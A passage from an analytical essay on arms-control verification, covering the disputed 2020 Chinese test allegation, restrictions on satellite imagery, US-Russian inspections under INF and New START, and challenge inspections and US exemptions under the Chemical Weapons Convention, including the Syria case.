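The photographs of Iraq were genuine, but analysts were wrong about what the trucks contained and what the tubes were for. Inspectors could examine these in person, but they had not cleared Iraq. Blix still had open questions about nerve agent and anthrax, and wanted some more months. The inspectors also used national means themselves, including American U-2 aircraft that flew over Iraq on their behalf. Private evidence is sometimes correct. The photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba that the United States showed the Security Council in 1962 were genuine and accurately described. In Iraq, the inspectors' findings did not bind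 the United States, which judged Iraq's compliance for itself and acted on that judgement.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. It was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its test ban obligations, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

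JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records that the CTBTO responded the same day, saying its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February its head, Robert Floyd, added that the network had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on the day in question. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more. These events were far below that, and the data alone could not establish their cause.

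On the same day, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released some of the American evidence. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event there. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

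Independent scientists were less sure. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the right time. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were stronger than its shear waves, which shake it sideways. That could point to an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The CTBTO located its two events roughly 60 km apart, which fits poorly with one explosion, although locations for such faint signals are very uncertain.

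The decoupling claim is physically possible. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes, far below the network's general threshold for identifying explosions. Near a known test site, comparing signals with records of old explosions can lower the detection threshold to a few tonnes, according to a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which Liang also cites. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, used a similar comparison method to re-examine that day's records. He set out three possibilities: an event below the network's threshold, an event that its data centre missed, or no event at all.

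China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. That motive is plausible, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the announcement just before making his allegation. Such a motive would not make the allegation false, but the United States chose when to make it, more than five years after the event, and which evidence to release. The public evidence does not prove that the event was a nuclear test.

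An on-site inspection could look for radioactive gas, or for fresh tunnelling and collapsed ground, but as Floyd pointed out, the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. The United States therefore cannot ask the test ban's inspectors to check its accusation, partly because it has not ratified the treaty itself, and China has no international procedure for clearing its name.

The two governments have since handled the matter between themselves. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been quietly talking with China about its arsenal amid doubts about its compliance, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment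 aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026)). A week later, news outlets reported that the two countries had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. China had raised the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Western reports, wrote in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. If such visits take place, other countries will again have to rely on what the two governments tell them.

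### Images for sale

Commercial satellites have given outsiders some of what France wanted in 1978. In 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used them to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China, and other private analysts spotted new underground facilities at China's Lop Nur test site within days. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg (2021), in *Commercial satellites — not US intelligence — revealed China's missile program*, saw this as a sign that governments no longer controlled such information. Like spy satellites, however, commercial ones can show drilling at Lop Nur but not whether anyone set off a small explosion in a tunnel there.

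Governments can also still restrict commercial satellite images. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to those it supplied through a government programme, then restored it several days later. A much wider restriction followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company with one of the largest fleets of imaging satellites, first delayed its Middle East images by 14 days to keep adversaries from using them in attacks, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*. On 4 April it said it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely at the American government's request, as Shakil reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). The restriction covered images dating back to 9 March.

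The government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same "voluntarily", according to a Planet email quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the sky go dark*. American companies have reasons to agree, because they need government licences and the government is their biggest customer, as the researcher Ollie Ballinger pointed out in a New York Times video, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (2026). They had also helped to keep most current images from the press after the attacks of September 2001, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*.

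Security is a real reason to withhold pictures of a battlefield, though the Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. The restriction also protected the United States from scrutiny. Pasternack reports in *Blind spots* that, early in the war, several news outlets showed that a strike that killed 175 people at an Iranian elementary school had probably been American, which the Pentagon at first disputed. Outside analysts lost their view of Iran at a particularly bad time, because the IAEA was also unable to draw conclusions about nuclear material at several facilities there.

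Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that Washington could not have blacked out the region completely, because European and Chinese companies also sell images, but that selective limits can still have real consequences. A buyer who switches to a Chinese supplier then depends on a company that Beijing can pressure.

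Commercial images have narrowed the gap between governments with their own satellites and everyone else, most of all for large construction projects in peacetime. Chinese silos take years to build, and a delay of a few months in getting images would not have hidden them. The gap is much wider in a crisis, when those governments can still look and everyone else has to ask a supplier.

A richer state can buy more certain access to satellite capacity. In 2026 Germany's interior ministry contracted with Planet's German subsidiary for capacity reserved for German civil authorities, with the data held on European servers (Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026)). That makes Germany less exposed to a request from Washington, though a Californian company still owns its supplier.

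## 1987 to 2026: inspections the United States and Russia accepted from each other

Satellite images showed how many missile silos a country had, but not what was inside a container leaving a factory or how many warheads a missile carried. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to start admitting each other's inspectors. For the next three decades the two main rivals opened missile bases and factories to each other. Their inspections are the strongest counterexample to the idea that great powers never accept intrusive inspection.

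### Living at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side watching.

After that, each side had to be sure the other was not building more. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Later they also had an X-ray machine to look inside missile canisters. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch on the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made motors for the American Pershing II.

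The United States had at first proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere. It dropped the idea in 1987 once the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept it, partly because Soviet inspectors could have used the same right to visit American intelligence sites and weapons plants unrelated to the treaty.

The burden also fell on countries with no say in the inspections. West Germany, Italy, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had to admit Soviet inspectors to bases for American missiles but gained no right to inspect anything in the Soviet Union.

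Baker found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty or of the two inspected treaties on long-range missiles that followed, START and New START. But that record would not include undetected violations, and the best-known detection came from US intelligence, not from inspectors. In 2014, thirteen years after INF inspections had ended, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

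### From START to New START

Baker points out that the two governments tried inspections on medium-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones, where more was at stake. START, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, so the treaty covered 70 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Many of START's provisions reflected the suspicions of the late Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

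New START took effect in February 2011. It allowed the United States and Russia to each deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, down from 28 short-notice inspections under START.

Americans debating ratification disagreed about whether New START's verification system was weaker than START's. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* counted twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under START, along with permanent monitoring of plants that assembled mobile missiles, and argued that little of the old system had survived intact. Supporters, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Verification of New START*, argued that one New START inspection at a missile base accomplished as much as two under START, because inspectors could check the base's data and count a missile's warheads on the same visit.

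Admiral Mullen, then America's top military officer, said there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility" under New START as before, in a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The rate doubles only if each of the ten double-purpose inspections counts as two, which gives 0.8 inspections for each of Russia's 35 sites, up from 0.4 under START. If each visit counts once, the 18 visits come to about 0.5 per site.

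The critics were right that the United States lost something when New START ended its resident inspections at Votkinsk. Under START, its inspectors had stayed on there to count mobile missiles as they left the plant. But by the time of New START, only Russia was hosting resident inspectors, because the United States no longer built missiles of the kind that START let Russia monitor. In place of resident inspections, New START required Russia to announce new missiles before they left the plant.

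### One inspection, step by step

If the United States wants to inspect a Russian missile base, it gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team is coming, without naming the base. After the team lands at an agreed airport, its leader has four hours to name the site and type of inspection. Russia must then stop moving missiles and containers out of the site and bring the team there within 24 hours.

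Russian officials may examine a US inspection team's equipment and impound anything that could serve a purpose other than inspection. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* lists the permitted items, including two 30-metre tape measures, ten torches and two pocket calculators. Inspectors may not use their own electronics at the site. If they want a photograph of something doubtful, a Russian escort takes it with a Russian camera, and the inspectors check that the print is sharp.

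At the base, the escorts tell the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carries, and the inspectors choose one missile to check. They can read its serial number, which Russia has to put on every missile and report to the United States.

A Russian crew then prepares the top of the missile for viewing. The inspectors need to know that nobody removes a warhead during this work. START let inspectors look inside the crew's vehicles before and after the viewing, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*. New START has similar precautions. If the crew removes something from the missile where the inspectors can't see, the inspectors may look over the work area first, then watch or seal every exit.

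The inspectors finally see a set of covered cones. These are reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Russia may cover each one to hide its shape, as long as the inspectors can still count them. If Russia has declared three warheads, the inspectors should count three cones.

Other objects may sit beside the warheads, such as decoys, and Russia may declare them non-nuclear. The inspectors can ask for a neutron test, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. An escort first measures the natural background twice, at least 50 metres from the missile, and averages the two counts. The comparison number is:

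background + 4 × √background

If the average background is 100 counts, the comparison number is 100 plus four times its square root, or 140. Random counts usually vary by about their square root, so the count from a harmless object should almost never exceed 140. The escort then holds the detector near the object, at a point the inspectors choose. Russia may put up shields to block neutrons from the real warheads, but not between the detector and the object under test.

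Inspectors did not measure the covered warheads, so they learned nothing about their design. They also got no proof that the cones contained warheads, but the treaty did not need it because it set an upper limit, and Russia had nothing to gain by declaring a dummy as a warhead.

At the end of an inspection, both sides can record any disagreement in the report. Disagreements they cannot settle at the base go to a commission of the two governments, and no outside body rules on them.

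Inspectors counted the warheads on one missile per visit, so they saw only a small sample. If a tenth of Russia's missiles carried extra warheads and American inspectors checked ten at random in a year, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one missile in fifty carried extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring large-scale cheating than at catching a small excess.

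### Using the quota

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten could take place at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count warheads, and eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots. By October 2012, in the second treaty year, the United States had carried out 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to a State Department table, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

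The State Department put the total number of inspections under the treaty at 328. The two countries were allowed 36 a year between them, or 324 over nine years, and inspections ran for nine full treaty years and a few weeks of a tenth, so they used practically every inspection they were allowed. The inspected side had to be constantly ready. *Russians are coming to inspect*, an article from F. E. Warren AFB, an American missile base, explains that a Russian team could arrive about every three weeks.

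### Why the exchange worked

Both governments wanted inspections because inspectors could count the warheads on a particular missile, which satellites could not. Their arsenals were similar in size and under the same limits, so the access each side gained was about as valuable as the access it gave. They also exchanged data from equal numbers of missile test flights, up to five a year.

Each side could also respond quickly if the other misbehaved. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team, told reporters in 2012 that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An American base commander who obstructed a Russian team could therefore expect an American team in Russia to have trouble too. States without nuclear weapons have no such leverage over the IAEA, because it has no reactors for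 them to inspect.

Leaving out other countries also helped. In 1946 Gromyko had objected to an authority that could outvote Moscow, but under these treaties nobody could outvote either side. Any secrets inspectors learned went to one rival, which already had most of the relevant technology, instead of to an international staff from dozens of countries.

### Who inspects whom in other treaties

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keep a database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used it to design an inspectorate for AI, count 33 treaties in the database. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives the number as 31.

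In bilateral treaties, the parties check each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms, or 95 per cent. In multilateral treaties they do so in 53 per cent, and international bodies do the rest. All seven bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties, as are the clauses against interfering with satellites.

International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they are responsible for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. They also have more access to whole areas, while parties inspecting each other tend to examine particular items closely, as New START inspectors did with a single missile.

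Chennery and colleagues call the number of parties the dominant predictor of who inspects, but a predictor is not necessarily a cause. With only two parties, mutual inspection is the obvious arrangement. Many of the bilateral mechanisms also come from the same two governments, which reused old provisions, so they are not separate tests of what works. New START's verification, for example, was adapted from START's.

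The counts also cannot separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of the weapons involved. Bilateral treaties mostly limited missiles that two rivals owned in large numbers, while multilateral ones often covered materials that many countries use in industry. The database contains only treaties that governments agreed on, so it omits any proposals that failed because of inspection disputes. It also counts a mechanism the same way whether inspectors used it hundreds of times or never.

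Chennery and colleagues infer from the challenge figures that institutional credibility matters. They may be right, but 13 cases is a small sample, and negotiators could have chosen international inspectors simply because dozens of countries cannot easily organise inspections of one another.

### How the inspections ended

The two countries agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and they never resumed. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia refused. It said that Western restrictions on flights and visas would keep its inspectors out of the United States while American teams could still reach Russia. Washington denied this, but the complaint was about reciprocity, which the inspections had depended on.

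On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he said Russia would not return until the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks would have to involve France and the United Kingdom. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and measurements from missile tests, and the United States did the same in response. The threat of retaliation had given both sides a good reason to continue the exchange while they valued it, but once Russia was willing to give up access to American bases, the United States could only deny it that access in return.

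Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, and the United States had to judge whether it did using its own satellites and other intelligence. The United States concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but that it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. An inspection might not have settled the question, because each team could check so few missiles, but without inspections Russia had no agreed way to answer the accusation.

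New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but his government let the deadline pass without accepting. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that on the day the treaty expired, he called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

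### What is left

No agreement has replaced New START's inspections or its exchange of data on weapons. Each country still monitors the other by its own means, although New START's promises not to interfere with those means have lapsed. A separate 1988 agreement provides for notice of long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it. These notices help each side avoid mistaking a test for an attack, but they do not show how many warheads a missile carries.

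The missing information matters because warhead numbers can change faster than missile numbers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads each on average and could carry eight. Adding the extra warheads across the fleet would take months, far less time than building new submarines. If both countries loaded their missiles and bombers to the maximum, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The federation thinks this is highly unlikely.

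The federation considers on-site inspections politically implausible for now. One of its contributors has helped propose an alternative, cooperative technical means, in which states would use their own or commercial satellites to check numbers of launchers and track bombers. This seems more achievable than new inspections, but it would leave the warheads on each missile uncounted, much as in 1972.

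On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

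China has never accepted inspections of this kind, and it has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The same access would burden China more, because a state with fewer weapons depends more on hiding them, and showing an adversary where they are could expose a larger share of its force to a first strike. The American and Russian inspections never covered French or British nuclear forces either.

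Non-weapon states were never part of the arrangement and had no means of preserving it. In March 2026 twelve of them, including Germany, Japan and Nigeria, proposed that the NPT review conference call for new verifiable agreements. All twelve were still under IAEA inspection. Their paper, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), noted that New START's expiry had left no legally binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states on the size or deployment of their arsenals.

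## 1992 to 2001: chemical inspections for every state and the American right to refuse

New START and the treaties before it let two rivals inspect each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which negotiators finished in 1992, sends the same international inspectors to every country that joins. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Mathews, who wrote about the treaty's first review conference, says some people in 1992 expected at least three or four such requests a year.

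The United States first proposed inspections with no right of refusal in 1984, when Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Amy Smithson, an American chemical weapons specialist, recalls in *Still Rudderless* that the draft shocked other governments because arms control then relied entirely on satellites and other national means. In 1998, Congress gave the American president a right to refuse inspections.

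### The same ban for everyone

Unlike the NPT, the CWC lets no party keep the weapons it restricts. In Article I, "each State Party" promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire or keep chemical weapons (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *CWC Text Excerpts*).

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members, so a clean inspection of an American chemical plant is evidence that the United States is keeping its promise, just as it would be in Japan. A clean result at an American nuclear power station proves little, because the United States may lawfully build nuclear bombs.

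Some provisions still favour larger states. Countries take turns on the treaty's 41-member Executive Council partly according to the importance of their chemical industries, as Bowman (2002) explains in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty is also more lenient about military bases abroad. According to Masahiko Asada's study of challenge inspections, in the same book as Mathews, a party with a base in a country outside the treaty must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, but has probably not broken the treaty if the host country still refuses. Few states apart from the great powers have such bases, and this gap in inspections has shrunk as nearly every country has joined the treaty.

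### How a challenge inspection would work

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the best illustration is a hypothetical one. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a scenario that 28 experts from eight countries worked through in Washington. The suspect is a fictional country, D.I.R.E., which has joined the treaty and declared no chemical weapons. A factory worker there has told an American doctor that his plant makes "gas warfare agents". American intelligence has also intercepted a call in which two managers argue about a shortage of chemicals, including a nerve agent ingredient, for a defence ministry order. Infrared images show unusual night work at the plant.

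The United States could first ask D.I.R.E. for an explanation, which it would have to give within 10 days. The treaty encourages this step but does not require it, and in the scenario the United States skips it and requests an inspection. The request has to name the country, the airport where the team will land, the type and size of the site, and the suspected violation, and it has to include the information behind the suspicion. The United States can withhold the exact location until shortly before the host gets its 12 hours' notice.

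If an American official delivers the request at 7:45 on a Monday morning, the Executive Council has until 7:45 that evening to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the council's 41 members. The United States sits on the council in this scenario but may not take part in the decision, so the inspection goes ahead if ten of the other 40 members abstain or stay away. Asada concludes that a requested inspection would take place almost automatically.

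Getting there could be harder. The OPCW thinks it needs 30 people, none of them American or from D.I.R.E. Only two airlines fly there from Amsterdam, each with one flight a day and room for ten inspectors, so the team cannot all arrive on the same day.

The Americans have drawn a line around the area they want inspected. Under the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the line has to run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. D.I.R.E. can propose a different line, but it has to enclose the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, D.I.R.E.'s line becomes the official boundary. D.I.R.E. gains little from this, because it must still give access to the area inside the American line.

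While the argument continues, inspectors can work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary, where they may take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water. They can also inspect vehicles leaving the site, though not staff or their private cars.

D.I.R.E. may have five days, including the notice period, before it must let inspectors in, which is long enough to remove shells or documents. But Asada cites arms control experts who think production equipment is very difficult to clean, and that modern instruments would find traces of chemical agents in a reaction vessel even after a thorough wash. If they are right, the delay matters less than whether the inspectors reach the right vessel, which depends on what they can negotiate under managed access.

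D.I.R.E. may cite its constitutional rules on property and searches, but it must allow the greatest access it can within them. If it keeps the team out of a workshop, it must try to answer the suspicion in another way, perhaps with delivery records. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless D.I.R.E. agrees to extend it.

Inspectors submit preliminary findings within 72 hours of returning to headquarters. If the Executive Council concludes that the United States abused its right to request an inspection, it must consider whether the United States should pay some of the cost.

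### What Congress added

The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Senators attached 28 conditions that the White House had accepted, including a ban on sending samples abroad and a requirement for search warrants. The law implementing the treaty took another year and a half. President Clinton vetoed one bill containing it because the bill also included unrelated sanctions on Iran, and Congress then passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) as part of a large budget bill.

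The most contentious clause is section 307, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. It lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if the President decides the inspection could endanger national security.

Section 307 does not mention challenge inspections, so a President could also use it to turn away a routine visit to a commercial plant. It may also apply outside American territory, because the Act defines the United States to include all places under its jurisdiction or control. That seems to cover the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where the Cuban government has accused the United States of violating the treaty. Asada argues that the treaty itself would require the United States to admit inspectors there, even if Cuba had requested the inspection.

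The CWC allows a host to take the measures it needs to protect national security, but the host must still give inspectors some access. Section 307 lets the President block an inspection before it starts and, unlike the treaty, does not require the host to offer other proof. Its only stated limit is that a refusal must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons".

A President may choose not to use section 307, but the clause on samples flatly prohibits sending them abroad. Inspectors bring instruments, but according to Mathews, these can run restricted software that reports only whether treaty-related chemicals are present, and the OPCW's database did not cover all the chemicals that might serve as weapons. Inspectors may need a full laboratory to identify an unfamiliar substance.

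Congress also reduced the number of plants that inspectors would know about. Companies must declare large-scale work with certain commercial chemicals that could also help to make weapons, but mixtures with only a low concentration of them are exempt. For chemicals on the treaty's third list, American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on a threshold of 30 per cent, according to Smithson. Congress set it at 80 per cent. The list includes triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics but can also be an ingredient for a mustard agent. A plant making large amounts of a mixture that is half triethanolamine would have to declare it under the 30 per cent threshold but not under the 80 per cent one. A further exemption, for some by-products and waste streams, was meant mainly to help paper manufacturers.

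The Act lets the owner of a site refuse entry to inspectors "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue one once the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and that the visit meets the treaty's conditions. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so it must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion might satisfy the Executive Council but not an American judge, especially if the best evidence is secret.

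Other clauses guard against risks from the inspectors. An FBI agent must accompany every team, and an inspector whose conduct makes the United States liable for damages faces at least ten years of American sanctions.

### The case for the clauses and the case against

The warrant rules are the easiest to defend. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, and the treaty's negotiators allowed for such protections. In Asada's view, a government that tries and fails to get a warrant has not broken the treaty. Other countries' laws can also prevent inspections. Japan fines owners who refuse entry but does not force its way in, which may leave even more inspections undone than the US rules do.

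This argument does not support section 307, because a President who keeps inspectors out of an army depot is not protecting a private owner from an unreasonable search.

Supporters of section 307 and the sample ban argued instead that inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. In 1987, concern about military secrets had helped persuade the United States to drop its plan for almost unlimited missile inspections. Under the CWC, any member, including Iran, could request an inspection. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that inspections could reach farm businesses that used certain fertilisers or pesticides, and would be expensive for chemical companies.

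Clinton administration officials played down the clauses. Some described section 307 as standard wording to guard against frivolous requests, and others said no President would ever use it.

Smithson rejected both claims because the treaty already had a way to stop frivolous requests and an unused exemption could still do damage. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, likewise argued in 1998 that if nobody meant to use the clause, it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published before the Act passed, Smithson wrote that the proposed right of refusal "directly contradicts" the American obligation to accept challenge inspections. She added that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all agreed to the treaty's inspection rules.

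British experience supports her. Britain held trial challenge inspections at government sites, mainly to learn how to protect secrets. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, reported one lesson at the Washington workshop: the host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The hosts in these exercises did not face a hostile government's observer, but the trials still suggest that managed access can protect most of what section 307 was supposed to protect.

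The critics are right about the treaty, but they sometimes confuse having a power to refuse inspections with using it. The power alone does not stop an inspection. Using it would put the United States in breach, as Asada concludes, because the treaty contains no right of refusal and a state cannot excuse a violation by pointing to its own laws. The sample ban would cause trouble sooner, the first time inspectors in the United States wanted to use a foreign laboratory.

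American officials suggested avoiding that problem by giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory. Smithson doubted this would work. Other members had already insisted on weakening the inspectors' equipment and were unlikely to approve a sophisticated American laboratory. They also might not trust an American analysis of an American sample.

### Whether other countries followed

According to Smithson, two governments told José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad. Tucker reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that by 2001 India and Russia had taken first steps towards copying the American exemptions. Neither author names a country that had passed its own version of section 307, so the prediction that other states would copy the right of refusal remains unproven.

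There is better evidence that other states copied American behaviour during inspections. OPCW inspectors wanted to tag enough weapons in storage bunkers to check the declared stockpile. American officials at first proposed only two tags per bunker, mainly because they assumed that inspectors would want to sample every tagged weapon, which was slow and expensive. Smithson found that Russia and South Korea later gave the same reasons for limiting tags and samples, almost word for word. India objected to the use of weighing equipment after the United States had refused to let inspectors weigh its large containers of agent. Smithson relied partly on anonymous interviews, and she allows that India might have learned of the American refusal in some other way. All three governments also had their own reasons to want less inspection, though the American example made it easier to ask for.

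American delay had a more direct effect. The United States could not declare its chemical industry without an implementing law, and its declaration came only in May 2000, three years late. Until then, inspectors visited European plants but not American ones. In 1999, according to Tucker, the European states refused further inspections until the United States complied. Iran, whose declaration was also late, could point to the American delay.

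No President is known to have used section 307. Tucker in 2001 and Asada a few years later both discuss its use only as a possibility. According to Tucker, American officials have limited routine inspections in less drastic ways, by drawing a plant's boundaries narrowly and restricting access so much that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

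States have made many accusations. At the treaty's first review conference, in 2003, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. It also named Sudan as a concern. Cuba has accused the United States, but neither country requested an inspection over its accusations.

Asada offers several explanations for American reluctance to request inspections. Inspectors might find nothing at a guilty state's site, and the public would take that as proof of innocence, making it harder for the United States to justify acting alone. The United States had a similar concern during the negotiations, when it strongly opposed letting the OPCW's governing bodies decide whether a violation had occurred. A request might also reveal intelligence sources, damage relations with the suspected state or provoke a request in return.

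The last of these involves section 307 directly. If Iran demanded an inspection in retaliation, a President might have to choose between admitting the team and openly breaking the treaty. Tucker therefore suggested in 2001 that President George W. Bush promise not to use section 307 while in office. The United States could then request an inspection without the suspected country claiming the same right to refuse.

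Governments also disagree about when to use challenge inspections. Britain wanted them to happen fairly often, so that cheats would expect them. India replied that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". China, Russia, Iran and others argued that states must first exhaust every form of consultation. Asada finds that the treaty's wording does not support this requirement. But the longer states go without requesting an inspection, the more political the first request becomes.

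Section 307 can explain only part of this record. Britain, which argued for regular challenge inspections, did not request one either. The section could even make it easier for the United States to request an inspection, since a President who feared a retaliatory request would have a domestic legal basis for refusing it. No President has had a challenge inspection to refuse, so nobody knows what a President would do, and the fact that the power has gone unused is not evidence of restraint.

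### Syria

Syria was the strongest candidate for a first challenge inspection request. It joined the CWC in September 2013, during its civil war. Researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks in that war and attribute about 98 per cent of them to President Bashar al-Assad's government, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

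On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, and chlorine from it killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Paul Walker, an arms control specialist whom Greengarden interviewed, asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if its intelligence was specific enough to choose targets.

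OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre. In November 2016 the Executive Council had ordered two inspections a year there, separate from the challenge procedure. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW gave ten days' notice of a visit. Syria postponed it, citing security, and did not let the team in until 25 February. The inspectors did not see every area. After their second visit, in November 2017, the OPCW reported finding no listed chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the treaty.

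Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of attacking. In principle, that would have cut the notice from weeks to hours. The inspection might still have found nothing, because the host can limit sample tests to the chemicals on the treaty's lists, and chlorine is not on them. Chlorine is also legal to own for ordinary uses, so inspectors would have needed evidence that someone at Barzah intended it for weapons. Another clean report would have made the missile strikes harder to justify, which is the risk Asada described.

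Syria neither had nor claimed a legal right to refuse the inspectors. It delayed them for weeks by citing security risks, which are hard to disprove in a war. A weaker state can therefore get some of the benefit of section 307 without passing such a law, although it is punished more heavily for doing so. Syria later lost its vote at the OPCW.

### No inspectors for biological weapons

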